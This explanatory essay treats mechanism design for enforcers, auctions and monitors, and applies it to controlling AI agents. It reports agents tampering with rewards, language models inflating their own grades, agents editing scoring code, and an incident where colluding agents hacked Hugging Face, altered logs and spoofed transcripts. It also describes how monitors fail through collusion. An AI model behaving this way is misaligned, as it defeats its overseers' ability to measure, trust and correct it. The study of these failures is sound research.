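The sceptic is right that every model leaves something out, but it doesn't follow that researchers should keep enlarging their models until nothing is left out. Orseau and Ring, who also described the delusion box, came close to that with a model in which the agent is just a collection of bits inside the computation that runs the universe. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture every problem of being part of the world, but it makes "so few assumptions" that they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence. Researchers can't use a model that allows anything to happen to show that an agent will behave well.

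A larger model is better judged by whether its remaining assumption is easier to check than the one it replaced, and in Akbarpour and Li's model it is. Ann can't check whether the auctioneer charged her honestly, because she never sees Ben's bid, and an expert couldn't work it out from her receipt. She can check how much she paid and whether she has the painting. A good forgery might fool her, but she can show it to an expert.

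Causal influence diagrams also rely on a different kind of assumption from games. A game's results can be overturned if its list of actions leaves one out, as happened with the bribe. A diagram instead lists variables and the arrows between them. If the path rule shows that an agent has no reason to tamper with its reward function, that result covers every method of tampering, whether the agent exploits a software bug, deceives an engineer or does something nobody has thought of. This is why Everitt and colleagues can claim that their designs hold up against reward tampering however capable the agent becomes.

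That claim is more convincing for some arrows than for others. A TI-ignoring agent judges the future by its present reward function because its designers wrote it that way, and an engineer can confirm this by inspecting the program. Privacy, however, is an assumption about the outside world. A weak agent may have no means of showing its code to other machines, while a more capable one may find a way. If it does, the diagram needs a new arrow, and the old proof, though still valid, no longer applies.

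A bidder's best strategy in the ascending auction is the same whatever the auctioneer says, so the case for the auction doesn't depend on listing every lie the auctioneer could tell. This is why the auction remained credible when Banchio and colleagues added to the model first a secret cost and then a secret deal with one bidder. The sceptic's argument predicts that every design will fail in some larger model. The ascending auction hasn't failed so far, but it has been tested in only a few such models, and it still needs the right reserve.

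Some of the remaining assumptions are no easier to check than honesty was. Ann can't tell whether the seller made a private deal with Ben last week. Public announcements help with secret costs because anyone can compare a published reserve with what the seller told them, but no announcement can prove that a secret deal didn't happen. Sornwanee's seller no longer has to keep to a stated price, but she does have to keep a promise never to make a second offer, and bidders can't check that promise any more easily than the one it replaced.

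## Whether a chain of enforcers can end without a trusted one

An inspector who detects every evasion can still undo a fine by taking bribes. Suppose the trader again earns 3 by paying the sales tax and 5 by evading it. If the inspector keeps quiet in return for a bribe of *b*, the trader nets 5 − *b* by evading, which is more than 3 whenever *b* is less than 2.

The size of the bribe depends on what the inspector would lose by taking it. An inspector who would lose 1.5 might accept 1.7, which leaves the trader with 3.3. An inspector who would lose 2 or more will refuse any bribe small enough to make evasion worthwhile. The loss could be a clear conscience, a job or a reward for reporting the evasion, but unless it is conscience, somebody else has to impose it.

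A supervisor could dismiss corrupt inspectors, but the supervisor may take bribes too. If the trader pays 1.8, the inspector can keep 0.9 and give the supervisor the other 0.9. Ten officials could split the same bribe and get 0.18 each. A longer chain prevents the deal only if the officials needed for it would together lose at least 2 by taking part.

A trader might also threaten the inspector, which is cheaper than a bribe if the threat works. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) studies a monitor who may face intimidation as well as bribery.

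### Hurwicz's answers to the regress

If every guardian needs another, the chain of enforcers never ends. Letting each guardian watch several people only postpones the problem, because guardians have limited time. But Hurwicz observed that people do enforce many rules fairly well, and he looked for ways in which the chain might end. He disagreed both with the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to set guards over a wife because nobody could trust the guards, and with Glaucon in Plato's *Republic*, who finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard.

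Some punishments need no guard. Spikes at the unauthorised exits of a car park slash the tyres of anyone who drives out that way, and some tribes in what is now Washington State used to leave offenders on an island too far from shore for them to swim back. Hurwicz thought such devices were perhaps the least important way to end a chain of enforcers.

Hurwicz put more weight on people he called intervenors, who sympathise with the rules and have the power, money or standing to discourage corruption among the guardians below them. They need both, since an honest clerk can refuse a bribe but can't stop a dishonest superior from taking one. He thought intervenors were rare but real, and that well-functioning societies try to choose their judges and rulers from among them. This ends the chain with a trusted person, so it works only if a society can recognise such people.

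Voters can end the chain without being especially honest. Suppose the inspectors and their supervisors are all corrupt, but the supervisors are elected. Citizens who suffer from the corruption can vote the supervisors out, which gives the new supervisors a selfish reason to behave. The chain becomes a loop, because the inspectors police the same citizens who can remove the supervisors. This works only if voters find out about the corruption and someone counts the votes honestly.

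Ambition can also end a chain of enforcers. In one case Hurwicz describes, members of an agency took bribes and gave a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage further up. Senior judicial officials, who were not elected, set up a sting and had the corrupt members arrested. The operation advanced the officials' careers and protected them from blame. Hurwicz did not claim that self-interest will always end a chain. He gave Prohibition in the United States as an example of a law that nobody enforced effectively.

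### Guards who watch one another

Hurwicz also imagined three guards in a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. The circle needs no fourth guard, but it works only if watching someone makes them honest, which is the point in dispute.

Suppose three guards watch one another in a circle and the treasure they protect is worth 90. A guard who steals alone risks being reported by the guard watching them, but if all three agree to take 30 each, nobody is left to report them. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, objects that the circle seems vulnerable to such collusion, partly because each guard has some indirect control over the guard who watches them. Guard 1 could offer to overlook guard 3's failings if guard 3 overlooks guard 2's, and so on round the circle.

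Mutual punishment can even strengthen a conspiracy. *Peer discipline and incentives within groups* (Levine and Modica, 2016) studies how a colluding group punishes members who break ranks. Because punishing others burdens the punisher, the group must also punish members who fail to do it, and the paper points out that such punishment cannot have a definite end. The same arrangement could therefore hold together three thieves as well as three honest guards.

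Designers can at least make collusion require more participants. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) defines a decision process as having *k*-oversight if at least *k* participants could each have prevented any harm that occurs. In its example, six factories dump waste in turn, each into one of two lakes within its reach, and the fish in a lake die if four factories choose it. Three AI agents decide for the factories, one for 1 and 4, one for 2 and 5, and one for 3 and 6.

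The first three factories can put at most two loads into any one lake. Only two of the remaining three can reach that lake, and different agents control them, so either agent can save the fish by choosing another lake. The process therefore has 2-oversight, and no single rogue agent can kill the fish unless another agent also fails to prevent it. Mohsen and Naumov prove that two agents with three factories each would give the same protection. More generally, whenever *k*-oversight is possible, *k* agents are enough to provide it. But an agent able to prevent harm may lack a reason to do so, and two agents that both gained from the harm would satisfy 2-oversight and still kill the fish.

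### Why a chain of paid monitors unravels

Strulovici's own model replaces the circle with a chain in which each monitor can be investigated by a new one. A citizen may commit a crime, and a monitor can investigate, which lowers the monitor's payoff. If the monitor accuses the citizen, a second monitor may investigate whether the accusation was honest. If the second monitor accuses the first, a third may investigate, and so on. The monitors care only about their own payoffs. Any monitor who discovers wrongdoing by the previous one can offer to hide it for a price.

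A monitor will report a discovery only if the reward is at least as large as the fine it triggers. Suppose the trader has evaded the tax and faces a fine of 4, while the inspector's reward for reporting it is 3. Both do better if the trader pays the inspector, say, 3.5 to hide the evasion. An inspector who loses only 2 by taking a bribe is enough to deter evasion, because the trader would have to pay a bribe of at least 2 and would rather obey the law. But the reward must be at least 4 to ensure that the inspector reports the evasions that do occur.

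A reward that large tempts the inspector to accuse innocent traders without investigating. Suppose the next monitor accuses 80% of inspectors who do this. The fine for a false accusation must then be at least 5 for the expected fine to reach 4. The next monitor's reward must also be at least 5, which makes false accusations tempting at that level too. The rewards grow by at least a quarter at each step, so the tenth monitor's would have to be about 30 and the twentieth's almost 280.

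Few investigations would go that far, but the distant rewards still affect the early monitors. If society can't pay more than a certain amount, some monitor along the chain has no reason to investigate honestly. The monitor before that one then has nothing to gain from honesty either, and so on back to the first inspector. Strulovici proves that truthful investigation is impossible if investigations sometimes miss guilt and rewards have an upper limit. He concludes that no one will guard the guardians when neighbours in the chain can strike deals and incentives are limited.

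The result depends heavily on his assumption that the monitors have no ethical motives. *Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure* (2025) shows that even a small chance of honesty can matter in a different setting, where several observers report on the same source. Its payment rule already makes truthful reporting one equilibrium, but there may be others in which the reports carry less information. If there is any chance that one observer always tells the truth, only the truthful equilibrium survives, because every other observer might be paired with the honest one. Nobody needs to know who the honest observer is. This result concerns observers who act separately, so it doesn't settle what happens when they can bribe each other.

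The kind of evidence matters as well. In *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?*, Strulovici (2020) asks whether a society of people without ethical motives can learn facts that only a few of them can observe directly. He finds that the answer depends on "information attrition", a condition about how much evidence is available. Scientists can check a colleague's claim by repeating the experiment, which police officers can't do with a crime.

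### Testing the monitor with planted violations

Even an inspector who refuses bribes may not bother to inspect if there are no evasions to find. Rahman's *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012) solves this by having the employer plant violations.

In his leading example, a restaurant owner hires someone to count the till each night and report any shortage. A flat wage gives the checker no reason to count. A bonus for reporting a shortage would lead the checker to report one every night, and a bonus for reporting a full till would lead the checker to report that every night. So the owner sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays the checker only for reporting a shortage, and on other nights only for reporting a full till.

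Suppose counting the till takes effort worth 1 to the checker, and the owner takes money from it one night in ten. She pays the checker 12 for correctly reporting a shortage and 1.33 for correctly reporting a full till.

| What the checker does | Average pay | Average after effort |
|---|---|---|
| Counts and reports truthfully | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Always reports a shortage without counting | 1.2 | 1.2 |
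| Always reports a full till without counting | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Counting pays the checker because it is the only way to find out which answer the owner wants. Real thefts weaken the scheme because a checker who reports one earns nothing that night. With these numbers, the checker would stop counting if staff stole money on more than one in six of the nights when the owner took none.

Many organisations run similar tests. The United States Transportation Security Administration superimposes images of bombs on airport X-ray screens, and the Government Accountability Office has smuggled nuclear materials across the border to test patrols. Police departments have dropped wallets containing marked money near officers to see whether the officers hand them in.

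A tax office could also use decoys against bribery. Suppose one offer in five comes from an undercover investigator, and an inspector who accepts such an offer loses a job worth 10. The inspector then expects to lose 2 by accepting any bribe, which is just enough to stop the trader.

Rahman also proves more generally that the chain can end with one monitor and an employer if the monitor has a finite number of options. Planted violations can deter the monitor from any departure from instructions that would change its reports in some situation. Other departures never change the reports, whatever anyone else does, and the employer can simply allow them. For example, a checker who finds a quicker way to count that always gives the same total still catches every shortage. The same reasoning applies to any departure from the quicker method. Because the monitor's options are finite, this process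 must stop at some behaviour that still detects violations and that the monitor cannot gain by abandoning undetected.

Frequent tests can be expensive, because the employer may have to ask a worker to stop working so that the monitor has something to find. Testing less often requires larger rewards. If the owner took money only one night in a hundred, the payment for reporting a shortage would have to rise to about 120. Rahman notes that such payments may be unrealistic, and that limits on pay restrict what an employer can achieve.

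Collusion is a bigger weakness, as Rahman admits. In his model of a workplace, the employer tests the monitor by secretly asking a worker to be idle. If the worker tells the monitor about the request, the monitor can give the right answer without looking. The employer can change the payments so that the worker gains nothing by volunteering this information, but the monitor could still buy it. Rahman thinks adding another worker can solve this. Strulovici points to a further danger, corruption between the employer and the monitored worker.

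The employer must also keep her promises. The restaurant owner could take money from the till, receive a correct report of a shortage and then, to save 12, deny having taken anything. Rahman assumes that people can verify what the employer asked for. A cryptographic commitment would be one way to allow this. Each evening the owner would commit to whether she had taken money, and she would open the commitment after the checker reports.

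With two workers, Rahman can remove the employer's financial reason to cheat. The monitor pays the workers when the reports match the employer's instructions, and pays them penalties when the reports are wrong. All the money moves between the monitor and the workers, so the employer neither gains nor loses. Rahman concludes that nobody needs to monitor the employer. This is convincing if nobody can bribe the employer, but with no stake in the result, she has little reason to refuse a bribe.

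### A weak monitor that sets a strong agent's rewards

The person in charge may know little about the work being supervised. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies a designer who relies on a weak but more easily understood AI system to supervise a stronger one. The designer doesn't know the exact aims of either system.

Their example is like setting a dial whose right setting is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the strong agent will learn the right setting. The designer wants that setting, the agent wants it plus a bias *b*, and the monitor wants it plus a bias *w*. Each party's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen setting and the one it wants. The monitor can't work out the right setting, but it can observe *b*, perhaps by reading the agent's written reasoning.

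The designer first has to decide how much power to give the monitor. The monitor could approve the agent's choice or replace it with a fixed setting of 1/2. Alternatively, it could choose which settings the agent may use, or choose the agent's rewards. The table gives the designer's average loss when the monitor's bias is 0.1.

| What the monitor may do | Agent has no bias | Agent's bias is 0.3 |
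|---|---|---|
| Approve the agent or impose 1/2 | 0 | 0.090 |
| Limit the permitted settings | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Choose any reward | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A monitor that can choose any reward corrects the agent's bias but substitutes its own. With these numbers, the designer does best with simple approval if the agent is biased less than about 9% of the time, and with letting the monitor choose any reward if the agent is biased more than about 12% of the time.

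Bergemann and colleagues then show that the designer can avoid the loss altogether by giving the monitor a menu of rewards to choose from. The monitor reports the agent's bias as *b̂*, and the agent receives a reward of −2*b̂a* for choosing a setting *a* between 0 and 1. Given its own aims, the agent then chooses the right setting plus *b* − *b̂*, where *b* is its true bias, so an accurate report cancels the bias exactly.

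If the menu contained nothing else, a monitor whose bias is 0.1 would report an agent's bias of 0.3 as 0.2, so that the agent would choose the monitor's favourite setting. The designer prevents this by also allowing two extreme settings, such as 1.8 and −0.8, and forbidding all other settings outside the range from 0 to 1. The designer sets the rewards for the extremes so that the agent chooses 1.8 only when it would like to go above 1, and −0.8 only when it would like to go below 0.

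If the monitor reports 0.2, the agent still chooses the monitor's favourite setting when the right setting is below 0.9, but jumps to 1.8 when the right setting is above 0.9. The monitor's average loss is then about 0.056, compared with 0.01 if it reports the truth. Overstating the bias would similarly send the agent to −0.8 when the right setting is low. The monitor therefore always does best by reporting accurately, and the agent chooses the right setting.

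The designer needs to know only a limit on the size of the monitor's bias. If the limit is 0.1, the upper extreme must be above about 1.56. A larger limit requires more distant extremes.

The threat works only if the designer is willing to let the agent choose 1.8. If the monitor expects the designer to step in and reduce the setting to 1, it loses almost nothing by reporting 0.2, so it will lie. In practice, designers would find it hard to promise not to intervene when a powerful system was about to do something extreme.

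The monitor must also observe the agent's bias precisely, because the extreme settings that punish its lies also punish its mistakes. If it honestly mistakes a bias of 0.3 for 0.25, the agent jumps to 1.8 whenever the right setting is above 0.95. The designer's average loss is then about 0.036, more than three times the loss with a perfectly informed monitor that has a bias of 0.1 and can choose any reward.

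Bergemann and colleagues assume that the designer knows every possible action, even if she doesn't know which ones a particular agent can take. An agent that can take an action not on her list, such as bribing the monitor to make a false report, could escape the scheme. The agent must also receive exactly the rewards the menu specifies. If it could rewrite its own reward, as in the grid of rocks and diamonds, the monitor's choice would make no difference. Bergemann and colleagues describe their framework as static and note that in practice a designer might change the mechanism after seeing what the agents do.

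### What people still have to trust

Whether the regress can end depends mainly on whether the participants can make secret deals. Strulovici allows any two neighbours to make such deals and finds that no chain of selfish monitors works when rewards are limited. Rahman, and Bergemann and colleagues, are more hopeful, but in their basic models nobody can buy a report or a secret. These results are compatible, so an institution's prospects depend on how easily its members can collude and how much they would lose if caught.

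When collusion is difficult, the chain can end without anyone who is honest by nature. Voters can remove corrupt officials for selfish reasons, and Rahman's monitor works for the money. But people still have to trust someone or something to carry out the arrangement. An election needs an honest count, a device needs a competent maker, and Rahman's scheme needs workers who keep the tests secret and an employer who pays as promised. The weak monitor's menu needs a reward process that the agent can't alter and a designer who will stand by her threat.

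Some of these requirements are much easier to check than an inspector's honesty. Observers can recount votes, and a sealed record can show whether the restaurant owner took the money. A designer's promise not to intervene is harder to verify, because if the menu works, nobody sees her keep it. Rahman assumes that the person at the top will follow the announced rules, as do Bergemann and colleagues. Akbarpour and Li set out to remove this assumption from auctions.

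## What experiments with people and AI agents have found

Akbarpour and Li assume that the auctioneer cheats whenever she would profit and nobody would notice. Strulovici assumes that monitors are just as selfish, and Everitt and colleagues assume that a standard agent takes whatever route leads to the most reward. Researchers have tested some of these assumptions on people, simulated agents and language models. Most of the tests are small or artificial, but they suggest that sellers and agents often respond to the incentives in the models, though not exactly as the models predict.

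### Sellers who could overcharge

Dianat and Freer tested credibility with 285 people in a laboratory at the University of East Anglia. Each auction had two buyers and one seller, and the buyers' values were random whole numbers from 0 to 100. Participants kept the same role for ten rounds, but the groups changed anonymously after each round, so no seller could gain or lose a reputation. Twenty tokens were worth £1.

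Some groups took part in a first-price auction and others in a second-price auction, and in both the seller had no choices. In a third version, everyone read the rules of the second-price auction, but the seller saw both bids and could pick either buyer and charge anything up to that buyer's bid. The winner learned only the price they paid. These sellers had the same opportunity as the Connecticut auctioneer with his elderly mail bidder. In theory, the seller should always charge the winner's full bid, and buyers who expect this should bid half their value, as in a first-price auction.

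The 48 sellers with this freedom cheated often, but usually by less than they could have. They sold to the higher bidder in 476 of 480 auctions and overcharged in about four out of five. Three sellers never overcharged, 22 did so in some rounds, and 23 did so in every round. Only six took the whole difference between the two bids every time, and the average seller took 60% of it. If Ann bid 83 and Ben bid 50, the average seller would have charged Ann about 70, which is 20 more than the rules allowed and 13 less than the seller could have charged.

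Sellers were more likely to overcharge when they stood to gain more from it. Each additional ten tokens between the bids raised the probability by about four percentage points. Sellers also seemed to take more in the last five rounds than in the first five, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the difference is real, sellers move closer to the theory's prediction as they gain experience.

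Dianat and Freer suspected that sellers dislike rule-breaking itself, even when nobody can catch them. They ran another version with 72 new people, in which the seller had the same powers but the instructions left out the pricing rule. These sellers took 27 percentage points more of the difference between the bids. Since kindness towards buyers would have restrained both groups, the stated rule itself seems to have cut overcharging by almost a third.

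This result weakens the case for models in which people follow rules only when they gain from it, and gives some support to Hurwicz's view that a few guardians are honest for reasons of their own. But it doesn't justify relying on a seller's conscience, since 45 of the 48 sellers overcharged somebody. The stakes were also small, with 30 tokens worth £1.50. A professional auctioneer has more practice and much more to gain from each lie.

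### What the buyers expected

The table compares the buyers' average bids with the theory. The last column gives the seller's average revenue in tokens.

| Auction | Predicted bid, as a share of value | Observed bid, as a share of value | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 50% | 74% | 50 |
| Second-price, seller free to cheat | 50% | 83% | 53 |
| Second-price, rules applied | 100% | 101% | 36 |

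Laboratory bidders commonly bid too much in first-price auctions, so comparing the rows is more useful than looking at the gap between 83% and 50%, which does not measure trust. Buyers who faced a seller free to cheat bid less than buyers in the honest second-price auction and more than buyers in the first-price auction. Buyers should bid this way if they expect a price between the two bids, and they were right to expect it. When the instructions left out the rule, buyers bid 75% of their value, almost the same as in the first-price auction.

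Buyers' suspicion reduced what honest sellers could earn, as Porter and Shoham's model predicts. A seller who always charged the lower bid would have earned about 18% less in the second row than in the third, because bids were that much lower. Sellers as a group still earned more in the second row. But Dianat and Freer's buyers had to take part, whereas in real markets some would have stayed away. First-price auctions brought in nearly as much, and the difference was not statistically significant in the last five rounds, so a seller worried about trust would have lost little by choosing that format.

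The experiment did not include an ascending auction, where Akbarpour and Li's prediction is more surprising because the auctioneer can lie without being caught but still does better by being honest. A dislike of breaking rules would only make honesty more likely. The prediction could still fail if auctioneers misjudged the odds and pushed the price up when they should have stopped.

### Simulated agents within reach of their feedback

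Most simulators follow the textbook assumption that nothing in the simulated world can affect the channel that delivers an agent's reward. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) removes that channel. In its three-dimensional rooms, the distance between two blocks on the floor represents the reward. A supervising program sets the reward by moving a block, and the agent learns from whatever distance it then reads. The blocks obey the same physics as everything else in the room, so an agent can change its own reward by knocking into them. A separate true score, hidden from the agent, measures how well it has done the task.

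Kumar and colleagues proposed the platform as a "unit test" that designers could run before using an agent in a setting where it might really tamper. Passing the test is weak evidence that an agent won't tamper elsewhere, since an agent that ignores two blocks might still mislead a person.

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained agents to collect apples in these rooms. Small apples were worth 1 each, and a large one behind a locked door was worth 10. Their remedy for tampering has two parts. First, a supervisor scores each action by its overall consequences, so the agent only has to pick the action with the best score now and has no reason to arrange opportunities to tamper later. Second, at each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and receives the supervisor's score for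 the other.

Suppose the supervisor gives 1 for collecting an apple and 0 for shoving a block, and that shoving a block adds 10 to the next score the agent reads. If the supervisor scores the action the agent takes, shoving gets 10 and collecting gets 1, so the agent learns to shove. If the action taken and the action scored are drawn separately, the extra 10 appears whenever the agent shoves, whichever action is being scored. Collecting then gets 11 and shoving gets 10 on steps where the agent shoves, and they get 1 and 0 on other steps. Collecting gets 1 more in both cases, so the agent learns to collect.

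| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with its reward out of reach | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard, with its reward in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Scored at once on the action it takes | 18% | 13.4 |
| Scored at once on a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent in the first row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate was presumably accidental. The agent in the last row tampered no more often. Most of the improvement came from the first part of the remedy. An agent scored immediately on its own actions tampered only when it came across a block on its way to the apples. This result may not hold in tasks where a single action can do more damage.

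The third row shows a weakness in defences that rely on catching the agent. The detector had recognised all the tampering by an earlier agent, but a new agent that trained against the detector eventually tampered without setting it off in 46% of episodes. This is the pattern that led Everitt, Kumar and Hutter to doubt that barriers would keep working.

Decoupled approval has demanding requirements too. The supervisor was a program derived from an agent that had trained with secure rewards, so it could score each action accurately. Human supervisors would often be unsure how good an action was. The mathematical guarantee also assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every score. An agent that persuaded its supervisor that shoving blocks was useful would raise the score of that one action, and drawing a second action for the supervisor to score would not help.

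### Judging an experience before learning from it

Everitt and colleagues' agent judges each plan by its current reward function. An ordinary network doesn't do this, because training just makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned reward. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) applies Everitt and colleagues' idea to learning by treating each new experience as a possible change to the agent.

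The agent stores its experiences, each consisting of a state, an action, the reward and the next state, and learns from samples of them. It also learns a model that predicts the reward for an action. When a new reward differs noticeably from the prediction, the method makes two copies of the agent. Both train for the same fixed number of steps, one on the existing store and the other on the store plus the new experience. The copies then act in a simulation, and the method scores the results using the original agent's reward model and its estimate of later rewards. It adds the new experience to the store only if the copy trained on it scores at least as well as the other. Otherwise, it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

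In one test, an agent learns to move a box upwards, then finds a tile that gives an unintended reward of 5. The quickest way to keep collecting the 5 is to move the box down. A copy of the agent that learns from this record heads for the tile. If the original agent's reward model, which still values moving the box up, gives that copy 3 points and the copy that did not learn from the record 8, the agent does not learn from the record and so does not develop the habit of heading for the tile. When Opryshko and colleagues changed the layout so that collecting the 5 did not interfere with moving the box up, the method accepted the records and the agent collected both rewards.

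The experiments covered four grid worlds and three simulated robots, with ten training runs each. Ordinary agents learned to collect the false rewards. Agents using the method had no access to the true reward but performed about as well as agents trained on it. In one grid, a version of the rocks-and-diamonds world, a switch set the reward for rocks to 10, and agents using the method kept collecting diamonds.

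An agent trained with this method may, like a TI-considering agent, defend its present values even if they start out wrong. Opryshko and colleagues therefore need starting data without cheating. In the robot tasks, random movements were enough because they rarely triggered the false reward. In the grid tasks, the agent first had to practise in a version without the cheat. In the box task, 300 steps of practice were enough in all ten runs, but without practice the agent did no better than an ordinary one.

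The checks also made training the robots take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual, even though the method checked only surprising rewards. The two copies acted in a simulation that followed the environment's true rules, though a learned simulation also worked in the box task. This matters most in a task where a bucket makes every tomato look watered, much like the delusion box. The method resisted the bucket only when its simulation kept track of which tomatoes were really wet, so the designers had in effect solved the problem of false observations beforehand.

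The benefit of the two copies is less clear. When Opryshko and colleagues dropped the comparison and stopped updating the reward model after the starting data, the agent matched one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. The comparison helped where the starting model contained errors. In one such task, a supervisor was sometimes absent, and the agent without the comparison learned to misbehave.

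Looking only one learning step ahead did not work either. A single step barely changes the agent's behaviour, and by the time its behaviour changes, the agent already estimates that the cheat is better. Using the current reward function to judge behaviour therefore helps only if it is done early enough.

Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the agent's scores for the two copies are never off by more than 1 point, it rejects every record that would lower the true score by more than 2 points. This guarantee covers one record at a time, so small losses could add up. The method also doesn't correct a badly chosen reward. In a well-known boat-racing game, an agent went round in circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing the race. If the reward model had learned that bonuses were worth collecting, the method would have allowed this.

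### Language models that mark their own work

Developers increasingly ask language models to assess their own answers during training. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) tested what happens when that assessment becomes the reward. They trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do simple arithmetic, judge whether film reviews were positive, and summarise news articles in one sentence.

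In one version, the reward was an outside measure of quality. In a second, the model also graded itself, but the grade did not affect the reward. In a third, the model's grade was its reward. The second and third versions used the same prompts, so any difference between them must come from the link between grade and reward.

The difference was largest for summaries, where good work is hard to define. When Llama's own grade was its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1, but the measured quality of its summaries stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the first version. Its grades exceeded the measured quality by about 0.92 on average. When the grades didn't affect the reward, this gap was still about 0.55, so more than half of the exaggeration was ordinary overconfidence. On the sentiment task, the gap was only about 0.20.

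Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about three-quarters of the answers right, so cheating did not always replace doing the task. Both models are far smaller than current ones, and inflating a grade is the easiest form of tampering, since the model only has to write a higher number. Africa and Ting also warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, for instance to influence whether its developers release it.

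### Agents that can edit their evaluator

Language models now write and run code, so the program that scores their work may be a file they can change. In *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026), agents had to improve a machine-learning model's test score in a workspace that also contained the scoring program. The agents ran on either TinyLlama or a larger model, Qwen, and had three tasks (predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging sentiment). The prompt asked for a better score and did not mention cheating.

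The agents changed the scoring program in half of the runs and never tried to read the hidden test data. When the researchers computed the score with a clean copy of the program kept outside the workspace, these changes did not affect the result, and the runs took about 25–31% longer. In a separate test with scripted attacks, protecting the scoring program and blocking access to the test data each stopped only the attack it was aimed at, so both were needed.

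Atinafu and Cohen count any edit to the scoring program as an attempt to tamper, so their tampering rate of one half may include clumsy or well-meant changes. They also used two kinds of agent and report the same rate for both language models, which would happen if one kind always edited the file and the other never did. The experiment is better evidence that a locked evaluator works against this kind of interference than that half of all agents cheat. Its threat model excludes agents that break out of the workspace.

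Anthropic's earlier study *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) tested whether a model would tamper with its reward without having practised it. The model was first trained on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious dishonesty, from agreeing with a user's politics to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. It then had access to a copy of the code that determined its reward. It changed that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, and hid the change in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful never changed the code in 100,000 trials.

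When Anthropic trained the model not to flatter users, tampering became much rarer but did not stop. Anthropic's usual harmlessness training made no significant difference. The experiment used a setting deliberately built to encourage cheating, in which the model was told it was in training and given a private place to reason. Anthropic did not claim that models in everyday use at the time would behave this way. The result matters because the cheating spread from one kind to another that training had never rewarded.

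*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) suggests that further training doesn't reliably undo such habits. It turns a set of small safety tests for reinforcement learning agents into text, with a visible reward and a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. Without any special training, leading models often scored well on the visible reward and badly on the hidden measure. Reinforcement learning with models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters did not correct this, because the models settled on a strategy that earned reward before they had tried the safe one. In a test of whether an agent lets people interrupt it, models that seemed safe on the hidden measure had misunderstood the environment.

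### Cheating outside the laboratory's small worlds

Recent evidence from more capable models comes from tests that were not designed to study tampering. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

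As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, the tests consist of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR normally counts breaking the rules or exploiting a loophole as a failure. The trade publication R&D World gives all three of its estimates:

| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure | About 11.3 hours |
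| Left out of the data | 71 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating discarded the results for several of the longest tasks, and the confidence interval around the middle estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. The model's behaviour is identical in all three rows, so a reader who wants to know what GPT-5.6 Sol can do gets three different figures for the same behaviour.

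METR's definition of cheating covers more than tampering, so the result shows that a capable model often breaks the rules of a test, but not how often it would interfere with the process that scores it. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's post.

In an incident the following month that bears more directly on that, agents in an OpenAI evaluation hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The contractor, Ryan Greenblatt (2026), published a summary under the same title. About 1,200 agents that were running separately used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had a general way to cheat in the evaluation. They then spent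 days trying to get the scorer to accept it, sometimes by trying to alter logs.

According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 700 agents took part in the attack, and the investigators concluded that the main motive was to understand how the scorer worked. This is close to what one would expect from Everitt and colleagues' diagrams, since the scorer lay between the agents' actions and their result. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne had similarly predicted that an advanced agent would investigate where its reward comes from.

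The investigators relied partly on transcripts to judge the agents' motives, and noze reports that 7% of those they examined were spoofed. Transcripts that agents can falsify are poor evidence of what the agents intended, though the attack also left other traces. The incident also shows the limits of Atinafu and Cohen's locked evaluator, because these agents left the space that such a defence assumes they will stay inside.

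### Whether trained networks pursue reward

Causal influence diagrams describe an agent that chooses actions because they lead to reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that training doesn't usually produce such an agent. In common training methods, reward is a number that an algorithm uses to strengthen or weaken whatever led to the network's recent actions. The network doesn't have to represent that number, let alone choose actions to increase it.

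In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. This strengthens whatever makes the robot notice rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later works out what the button does, it could press the button itself. Doing so would make it more likely to press it again, but nothing in its past has given it a reason to care about that. Similarly, people can know that a drug would be intensely rewarding and decline it because they don't want to become addicts.

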